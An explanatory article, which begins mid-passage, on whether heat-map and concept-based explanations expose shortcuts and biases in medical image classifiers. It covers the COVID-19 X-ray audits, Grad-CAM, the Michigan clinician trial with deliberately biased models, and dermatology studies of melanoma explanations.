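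They then used heat maps to look for the shortcuts. Their method, *Expected Gradients*, gradually turns a reference image (here an X-ray without COVID-19) into the patient's X-ray and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the letter that marks the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from journal figures, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm.

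When a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model might be responding to the patient's position or only to the darkness of the border. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also trained two networks to redraw the X-rays. One altered negative images to resemble positive ones, and the other did the opposite. They trained each against another network that learned to distinguish redrawn images from real ones. They also required an image converted in one direction and then back to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

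Comparing each X-ray with its redrawn version shows what distinguishes the two groups. Some changes made medical sense, such as cloudier lungs when the networks added COVID-19. But the networks also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

These differences exist in the images, but the classifiers might not have used them. DeGrave and colleagues checked by giving the redrawn X-rays to the classifiers, which reliably put them in the opposite class. So the redrawing had changed most of what the classifiers relied on, though the test didn't show which of the changes mattered.

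To find out, they edited individual X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In a negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The table shows the published outputs converted into probabilities.

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the marker from the positive one | 0.0001% | 50% |
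| Positive X-ray receives the marker from the negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray move to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For each edit, DeGrave and colleagues made 1,000 comparison images by altering randomly chosen patches of the same size. At most four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the real edit. A letter on the film had raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to an even chance. But the positive X-ray still scored very high without its marker, so the network was also using other features, whether signs in the lungs or more shortcuts. The table shows that the networks used these shortcuts, but it covers too few images to show how much their overall performance depended on them.

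Tests at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest in images from new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. Such shortcuts may account for some of the remaining 0.76. This weakens the argument from a track record, because even good results at a second hospital don't show that a network has learned to recognise the disease.

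The problem extends beyond COVID-19. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia networks on 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. DeGrave and colleagues cite this study as evidence that networks can learn from the text on an image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that collecting more data does not necessarily remove shortcuts. A larger dataset from the same two sources would contain the same lettering.

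### Dermatologists examine skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave and Janizek were training as both doctors and computer scientists, so they could interpret the X-rays themselves. For a follow-up study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists interpret the images. The researchers audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were phone apps that anyone could download.

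A generative model produced counterfactual versions of skin photographs, and the dermatologists described the changes in medical terms. Some were in features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou describes a classifier that had wrongly linked hairiness to the likelihood of melanoma.

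DeGrave and colleagues call the unexpected features only *potentially* undesirable. Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so a classifier that relies on it is likely to make mistakes when these change. The surrounding skin may be more informative because it can show sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. The generated images can show that a classifier uses the surrounding skin, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it should do so.

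Other researchers have since used similar methods. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) of Google describe a procedure in which experts from several fields review generated images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* extends the approach to microscope slides of tumours. It warns that people who look at heat maps may overestimate a model because they notice what confirms their expectations.

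Generated images have to be realistic, or the experts may describe the generator's mistakes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, tested whether eye specialists could tell generated images from real ones. They could not do so for photographs of the retina, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

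Many medical studies use Grad-CAM rather than Expected Gradients. Suppose a network has given an X-ray a high score for pneumonia. Its last convolutional layer contains *feature maps*. Each is a small grid of numbers that records where in the image a particular learned pattern appears. DenseNet-121, the main network in the COVID-19 audit, has 1,024 of these maps, each with only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

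Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of the pneumonia score for every cell, which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each feature map to give the map a single weight:

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*).

Here *y* is the pneumonia score, *A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together and replaces any negative total with zero:

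*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ α*ₖ* *A*ᵏ(*i*, *j*)).

Software then stretches this small grid over the X-ray and colours it.

In a simplified case, only two feature maps matter. One responds to haze and has a weight of 0.6, and the other responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.4. In one cell the haze map has a value of 2 and the clear-lung map has a value of 0.5, so the total is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 and the cell appears red. In another cell the values are 0.5 and 3. The total is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, which is negative, so Grad-CAM shows nothing there. The clear lung in that cell counted against pneumonia, but to the doctor it looks the same as a region that made no difference.

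The averaging step can also hide relevant features. In some networks, a feature map may have positive gradients in one half and equally large negative ones in the other. Its weight is then zero, so it disappears from the heat map even though changing it would change the score.

The grid is also coarse. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small nodule is marked by a patch much larger than the nodule. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' markings. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other six, but all seven did significantly worse than radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which fits the coarseness of the grid. Grad-CAM also located disease better when the network was more confident, so doctors are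 likely to get the least accurate maps in the doubtful cases where they most want help.

The benchmark does not measure how well a map exposes errors. A map that highlighted the letter in the corner of a COVID-19 X-ray would score close to zero, even though DeGrave and colleagues needed that kind of map to see the model's error.

### Whether the map depends on the model

A heat map can reveal a model's errors only if a different model would have produced a different map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first is the scrambling experiment that Durak and colleagues recount, which starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the image. In the second, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it can't learn anything meaningful about the images.

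*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates the shuffled-label test with a picture of a handwritten zero. The network recognised digits no better than chance, but many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of the zero. Of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient fully passed both checks. The plain gradient colours each pixel by how sensitive the score is to it.

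Some explanation methods fail because they multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness, which makes the original picture visible in the explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an example in which the outline of a bird stays visible no matter how much of the network the researchers scramble. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which draws the outlines in an image without using a trained model.

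Researchers still use the scrambling test for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and found that the classifier's maps changed a great deal after scrambling. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be too coarse to show a small lesion, or leave out the evidence against the diagnosis.

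### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to expect shortcuts before they made any heat maps, because they knew that the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on those shortcuts. They then tested three types of explanation: heat maps and similar methods, explanations in terms of concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced an output.

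None of them was effective when the user didn't know what the shortcut was, and they did especially poorly on shortcuts that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background. A heat map might highlight the background, but a person looking there would notice nothing odd. Heat-map methods also sometimes falsely indicated that a model relied on a shortcut, which could lead a developer to waste weeks repairing a sound model.

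*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. This line of research compares explanations from models that rely on a shortcut with those from models that don't. But a developer with one suspect model usually has no clean model to compare it with, and a difference that shows up in a statistical comparison may be too subtle for a person to notice in a picture.

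Another approach is to look for shortcuts directly in the training images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic network could use sharpness as a shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. No doctor would have noticed those differences from a heat map. However, the method finds only the properties that someone thought to build a detector for.

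### Why these errors came to light

A strange heat map for one patient is weak evidence that the model is faulty. Suppose that one model in ten relies on the letter in the corner of the X-ray. The heat maps of these faulty models highlight the letter in 30% of images, while those of sound models do so by accident in 5%. A doctor who sees the letter highlighted once should put the chance that the model is faulty at

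(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%.

An auditor who looks at 200 images will see the letter highlighted about 60 times if the model is faulty and about 10 times if it is sound, so there is little doubt which it is. Janizek makes the same point in an article by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the COVID-19 audit took place: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images." Caruana and colleagues could also see a pattern across many cases, because the asthma term in their pneumonia model summarised thousands of patients in one graph.

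The auditors also had far more time than a doctor has in a clinic. DeGrave and colleagues needed about a week to train each network that redrew X-rays, and they made thousands of edited images to check what the heat maps suggested.

They also knew enough medicine to recognise that something was wrong. The pneumonia researchers could reject the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous and that hospitals had sent these patients to intensive care. With a less familiar disease, they might have mistaken the rule for a discovery. Unexpected explanations are sometimes real discoveries, though, and a heat map can point to a sign of disease that people have overlooked.

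A clinician who sees one patient and one heat map has the medical knowledge, but she usually has no other cases to compare and no way to test the map by editing the image. She may still catch some of the model's errors, but the success of these audits is not evidence that she will.

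## Hospital clinicians given a biased model

In December 2023, the medical journal JAMA published a randomized trial of whether clinicians notice a model's faulty reasoning when a heat map reveals it. Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan gave hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, and showed about half of the clinicians heat maps as well. US rules on decision-support software assume that clinicians will catch mistakes if they can see the basis for a recommendation, and the researchers were testing that assumption.

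### The clinicians and the cases

The trial was a *vignette study*, in which clinicians judge cases presented in writing or pictures, outside real care. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 clinicians from 13 US states. They were hospitalists (physicians who look after patients on hospital wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34.

The survey contained nine vignettes about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that often comes from smoking. A patient can have any combination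 of the three, or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so a clinician who wrongly diagnoses pneumonia will probably give antibiotics the patient doesn't need.

The researchers scored the three judgements separately. If a patient had only heart failure and the clinician diagnosed both heart failure and pneumonia, two of her three judgements were right.

According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, the first two vignettes had no AI predictions, the next six did, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. In both groups, three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one.

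### How the researchers built the biased models

The AI scored each disease from 0 to 100 for every patient. The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases.

| Disease | Patients to whom the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Aged 80 or older |
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or above |
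| COPD | X-ray altered with an image filter |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases. The scores for the other two diseases still came from the standard model, and nobody told the clinicians which scores were biased. For example, a clinician in the pneumonia group assessing an 84-year-old woman with heart failure but no pneumonia would see the standard model's score for heart failure next to a high pneumonia score that reflected only her age.

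The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps laid over the X-ray. They appeared only when a score was above 50, which biased scores always were. The trial therefore shows whether heat maps help clinicians reject a disease that the patient doesn't have, but not whether they help when a model misses a disease and gives it a low score.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of the maps. The standard model's map, for a patient with pneumonia, marks part of the lung. For the biased pneumonia model, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its map, for a patient without pneumonia, marks the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density tends to fall with age. Some clinicians diagnosed that patient with pneumonia anyway.

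Such a map accurately reflects what the network relied on, but it is not plausible as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions. If heat maps can help doctors recognize a bad model, they should have done so here.

### What happened to accuracy

Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table compares this baseline with the four kinds of AI vignette, using accuracy figures from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

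| Predictions shown | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard, with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model's predictions were biased, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes zero, so chance could easily account for the difference.

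At best, going by the upper end of the interval, the maps recovered 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost, a little under two-thirds, so they did not fully undo the harm. They may still have reduced it, which makes the trial's conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate" the harm slightly too strong.

Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes a similar statement from the paper, that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models." But the registered outcomes were diagnostic and treatment accuracy, which measure recognition only indirectly. A clinician might have found the map strange and still diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was 84 and had a cough.

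There is little sign here of the false reassurance that Babic and colleagues worry explanations give. The clinicians with heat maps did slightly better when the predictions were biased, and the interval makes it unlikely that the maps made them worse by more than 2.7 points. The maps' apparent benefit of 1.5 points with the standard model is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals in the table, treating them as independent, puts it between −2 and 5 points.

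When clinicians saw no heat maps, most of the harm came from a drop in *specificity*, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is expected, because the biases only raised scores.

### How an average can hide the harm

A hospital that used such a model might see its overall accuracy improve. Let *b* be the share of patients in the group that the model misjudges, and suppose that the trial's estimates without heat maps apply. The average change in accuracy is then

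(1 − *b*) × 2.9 − *b* × 11.3.

If one patient in ten is over 80 and the model is biased against that group, average accuracy rises by about 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy for patients over 80 falls by 11.3. Auditors who looked only at the average would count the system as a success. Average accuracy falls only when patients over 80 make up more than about 20% of all patients, or about 33% if clinicians also see heat maps.

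Rohan Khera of Yale University and others raised a similar concern in an editorial published with the trial, according to AuntMinnieEurope. They say deferring to an AI may help patients where the model performs well and harm them where it doesn't. They also expect the usual time pressure on clinicians to worsen errors from automation bias.

### Why the heat maps did not help more

A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that such maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". In the Michigan trial, a patch over the spine showed where the network had found evidence, but not that it had estimated the patient's age. A clinician would have had to guess this from her knowledge of bone density.

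However, a clinician could doubt the score without guessing why the model had highlighted the bones, because pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. The lack of a reason therefore explains the result only if clinicians also misread the patch's location. They may have, because Grad-CAM's patches are coarse and the ribs and collar bones overlap the lungs on an X-ray. A clinician could have mistaken a patch on the bones for a misplaced patch on the lung. Jabbour likewise says, in the University of Michigan's account, that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The COPD bias was even harder to see, because a filter alters the whole image and no patch could show that it was the reason for the score.

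Heat maps can also mark a relevant region when the model's diagnosis is wrong. Haze low in the lung may be fluid from heart failure, and a model that labels it pneumonia would highlight the same area as one that labels it correctly. This is a serious weakness in practice, but it can't explain much of the result in this trial, because the researchers chose models whose maps highlighted irrelevant areas. Clinicians would probably find ordinary errors harder to spot than the ones in this trial.

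Perhaps the clinicians didn't suspect the model because they didn't know models can be biased this way. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 66.7% of them didn't know an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and that only 31.6% had used a decision-support tool before. The overall result is compatible with this explanation. If the third who did know had used the maps to avoid the whole loss, and the maps had had no effect on the rest, the average gain would have been about 3.8 points, which is inside the interval of −2.7 to 7.2.

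Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that a warning would not be enough. In their study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that recognises dog breeds was fit for use, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped. With it, they found evidence of a benefit only for TCAV, the concept-based method, and only when the shortcut was visible. The heat maps didn't help even then. The participants were not clinicians, but about half had trained a machine-learning model, so they were probably better than most doctors at this task.

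The clinicians also saw very few cases. Each clinician in the Michigan trial saw the biased model in only three vignettes, mixed with scores from the standard model, whereas the auditors who found shortcuts in COVID-19 networks looked at many images and tested their suspicions. Three cases are too few to conclude that a model always overrates pneumonia in old people. But a clinician can reject one prediction without judging the model as a whole, and an explanation map that highlighted the bones gave her grounds to do so the first time she saw it. The small number of cases therefore explains the clinicians' continued trust in the system better than it explains their individual errors.

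The difficulty of the cases may matter more. Unaided clinicians were right 73% of the time on what were in effect yes-or-no questions, so they were often unsure, and they had no quick way to check the AI's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify. A clinician who can't decide between pneumonia and heart failure may want the score to decide for her, and she has little else to go on if she rejects it. The trial's results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not compare easy and hard cases in a way that would test it.

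### Limits of the trial

The clinicians answered an online survey, so careless answers put no patient at risk. They were also younger than the average clinician. The Hospitalist adds that the trial included clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, routinely judge whether a mark on an X-ray is significant.

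The researchers tested only one type of explanation and did not train any group to read it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about other formats, or about clinicians who have practised with maps from both sound and faulty models.

The biases were extreme. A real model might lean towards pneumonia in older patients, but it would rarely give a high score to every patient over 80. Half of the AI vignettes also involved a biased model, far more than a hospital should expect. The loss of 11.3 points therefore does not estimate the effect of biased models in practice. But the extreme biases make the failure of the heat maps more telling, because a subtler bias would probably have produced less obvious maps.

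The researchers registered the trial in October 2023, more than eight months after they finished collecting data. This makes it harder to rule out that they chose their outcomes after seeing the results. The delay worries me less than it usually would, because the registered hypothesis was that heat maps would partly restore accuracy, and the results didn't confirm it.

In a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living, the researchers concluded that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI", though they could still help to identify its limitations. Jabbour wants developers to check a model for biased behaviour before hospitals start using it, and to work with clinicians while they build it. Responsibility for finding shortcuts would then return to people who can examine many cases.

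### A follow-up with ordinary errors

Much of the same team removed one of these limits in a later preregistered study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). They gave 259 clinicians in nine states vignettes about the same three diseases, but the wrong predictions were the model's own mistakes instead of planted biases. The clinicians saw scores without heat maps, so the study tests again whether bad predictions do harm, but it doesn't test the effect of explanations.

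The researchers also tried a different remedy: hiding wrong predictions and showing the message that the model "defers to you" instead. They chose which predictions to hide using the patients' true diagnoses, which a real system would not have, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. The table covers only the judgements for which the system would have hidden its prediction.

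| Outcome | No AI | Wrong predictions visible | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions cost the clinicians 12 points, so a model doesn't need an exaggerated bias to mislead them. This is close to the 11.3 points in the first trial, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the follow-up's measure is treatment, and only where the prediction was suspect. (The preregistered main outcome was diagnosis, which showed the same trends.)

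Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones, so withholding a prediction is not a simple substitute for explaining it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this.

The follow-up also gives some evidence on whether experience protects clinicians. Those who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points when they saw wrong predictions, compared with 12 for those who hadn't. Physicians lost 10 points, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for a shorter time, lost 18. The study was too small to test these differences properly, but even the more experienced groups did clearly worse than they had without AI.

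### Studies in which heat maps did better

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heat maps helped radiologists. Each radiologist looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, using either an AI score alone or the same score with a heat map. Those with the maps performed 4.7 points better (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Hatherley and colleagues cite the study in defence of explanations because it reports that experts with heat maps were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

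Several differences could explain why this result is better than Michigan's. The participants were radiologists looking for something small, easy to overlook and in a definite place in the image, so a map could show them where to look and they could check the spot themselves. A patch on the X-ray is much less help to a hospitalist who has to weigh it against a patient's history and blood tests. The AI also made few errors, and those were ordinary ones. Its published accuracy implies that it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised a false alarm on three of the other 43. Any evidence that maps helped radiologists overrule the AI therefore rests on five images.

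Results for other specialists are less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points they gained, compared with 2.9 of 4.4 points for the standard model in the Michigan trial.

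Hatherley and colleagues accept that heat maps have limits, and recommend combining them with information about how developers built a system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. In the Michigan trial, the heat map highlighted a patch over the bones but didn't show that the model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80. A note describing this fault would have given clinicians that information. But developers can write such a note only if they have already found the fault, and by then they may be able to fix it.

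## Melanoma explanations in the dermatologist's own terms

The heat maps in the Michigan trial marked a place on the X-ray, but clinicians had to guess what the network had found there. To remove this guesswork for melanoma, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg built a system that names the features dermatologists look for and outlines them on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports how these explanations affected dermatologists' accuracy, confidence and trust.

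A dermatologist who finds a suspicious streak in the area a heat map highlights will assume that the network responded to the streak, though it may have responded to a pen mark beside it. Few systems for skin cancer avoid this problem. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that used explanations. Seventeen used images, while only eight used written concepts familiar to dermatologists.

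### How the network learned the features

Dermatologists examine a suspicious lesion through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. Grey patterns, thick lines and black dots near the edge suggest melanoma. A single pattern in a single colour suggests a *nevus*, an ordinary mole. Chanda and colleagues compiled a list of such features and asked 14 dermatologists to apply it to 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, all diagnosed by biopsy. The dermatologists, who knew each diagnosis, chose the features that explained it and outlined where they saw them.

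The network then learned to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. Its training minimised the sum

*L* = *F* + 10 × *D*.

Here *F* measures the errors in the predicted features, and *D* is a penalty for looking in the wrong place. To compute *D*, the researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each feature and compared it with the region that the dermatologists had drawn:

overlap = 2 × shared area / (area of map + area of drawn region).

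The penalty *D* is one minus the average overlap. If a map covers 100 pixels, the drawn region covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is (2 × 40)/(100 + 60) = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. If the map lies entirely on the skin beside the mole, the penalty is 1.

The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, much like a checklist that dermatologists already use. These constraints did not reduce its accuracy. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network trained on the diagnoses alone.

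In Chanda and colleagues' network, average Grad-CAM values were 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times in the ordinary network. They take this as evidence that their network relies less on shortcuts such as pen marks. They are probably right, but the comparison favours their network because they trained it to produce maps of this kind.

### What the dermatologist sees

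Next to the photograph, the dermatologist reads the diagnosis and the name of each feature the system detected with confidence. A white outline on the lesion shows where each feature is, and the text grades the evidence as "strong" or "some". Two dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because the colour hid the lesion and they had to keep switching back to the plain image.

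The system can reach a diagnosis only through the named features, so they are closer to the real basis for its diagnosis than a second algorithm's approximation would be. The display is still incomplete. When no feature passes the threshold for strong evidence, the doctor sees only the most likely one, even though a diagnosis of melanoma requires two. She also can't find out why the network classified a patch as a grey pattern. But she can look at the outlined patch and judge for herself whether it is grey, which is much easier than working out why a pneumonia model has highlighted a collar bone.

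### Three rounds with the same lesions

In the second half of 2022, 116 participants completed the study. Of these, 115 were dermatologists, 33 of them still in training, and one was a specialist nurse. Each judged 15 images, about half of them melanomas, and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. In the first round they worked alone and also marked the features they saw. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they saw its explanation as well. In the last two rounds they also rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. At least two weeks separated the rounds, and nobody told the participants that the lesions were the same in each round.

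The AI's diagnosis raised balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. This comparison covers 109 people because seven had skipped the first round. The table shows what changed when the explanations were added. Its figures for confidence and trust are weighted averages of the published subgroup means.

| Measure | AI diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 points |
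| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | +2.4 points |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | +4.8 points |
| Confidence (1–10) | 7.52 | 7.78 | +0.26 |
| Trust (1–10) | 6.72 | 6.95 | +0.23 |

Chance could easily explain the change in accuracy and could also explain the increase in agreement with wrong advice. The increases in confidence, trust and overall agreement were statistically significant.

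Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but the averages in the table imply increases of about 3.5% for each. They may have averaged the percentage change for every image, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating goes from 5 to 8 and another from 8 to 5, the changes are +60% and −37.5%, which average about +11% even though the mean rating has not changed.

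The participants knew the AI's sensitivity and specificity in both rounds with AI, so the explanations raised confidence among people who already knew how accurate the system was. But the explanations always came in the last round, so some of the increase may have come from practice with the task or the lesions.

### What trust depended on

Trust depended mostly on whether the AI agreed with the doctor. The average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. The increase in agreement alone could account for more than a quarter of the increase in trust, since multiplying the 0.024 increase in agreement by the 2.75-point difference in ratings gives about 0.07.

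To test whether shared reasons mattered, Chanda and colleagues also compared the features each doctor had chosen in the first round with those the system detected. They used the same overlap formula, which gives 0 for no shared features and 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was low, at 0.27, and nearly the same as the 0.28 between pairs of doctors.

When doctor and AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust rose weakly with the overlap between their reasons (correlation 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues attribute this to one feature, "melanoma simulator", which describes a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the 14 dermatologists had chosen it for most nevi, so the AI often gave it as a reason, and many participants didn't accept it.

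### Following the dermatologists' eyes

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they used a new version of the system. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. About two-thirds used their own webcams for the eye tracking, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

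This time accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (*P* = 0.013). The smaller group with the dedicated tracker improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which could be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues suggest that explanations helped more than in the first study because the new system was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists did not have to rate confidence and trust. Practice may also have contributed, since the dermatologists again saw the explanations last.

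The new version is also less transparent. The researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it could learn from images without annotations. The displayed features no longer determine the diagnosis, so they may be plausible without reflecting how the network reached it.

The doctors' higher accuracy could have come from following the machine's advice more often. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor is right when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. The change in accuracy is therefore the extra right advice she follows minus the extra wrong advice she follows, while the change in agreement with the machine is the sum of the two. The changes in accuracy and agreement are enough to estimate how much extra right and wrong advice she follows.

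| Change when explanations were added, per 100 cases | First study | Eye-tracking study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| Cases in which doctor and AI agreed | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Right advice followed | +1.65 | +2.3 |
| Wrong advice followed | +0.75 | −0.5 |

In the first study, the doctors followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. In the second, they apparently followed more right advice and slightly less wrong advice. This estimate is rough, because the agreement figure covers only 753 cases, about 60% of the total, and the drop in wrong advice followed is tiny.

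The researchers measured effort by counting *fixations*, moments when the eye rests on one spot for about a third of a second.

| Average fixations per image | Doctor and AI agreed | Doctor and AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis with explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

The dermatologists made over a third more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had an explanation. Disagreement may have made them look harder, or difficult lesions may have caused both the disagreement and the extra fixations. Explanations added two or three fixations per image, perhaps only because there was more on the screen. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the rounds with and without explanations, so there is no sign that a poor explanation made doctors look again.

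### Whether the added confidence was warranted

The evidence on confidence and trust comes from the first study, because the eye-tracking study did not measure them. In it, explanations made dermatologists more confident but not clearly more accurate. That can still be an improvement, because a doctor who is right 73% of the time but feels only 60% sure should be more confident.

To find out whether the increase in confidence was warranted, researchers would have to split the ratings by whether the diagnosis was correct and by whether the AI's advice was correct. Explanations should raise confidence more for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. They should also raise it more when the AI's advice is correct, and ideally lower it when the advice is wrong.

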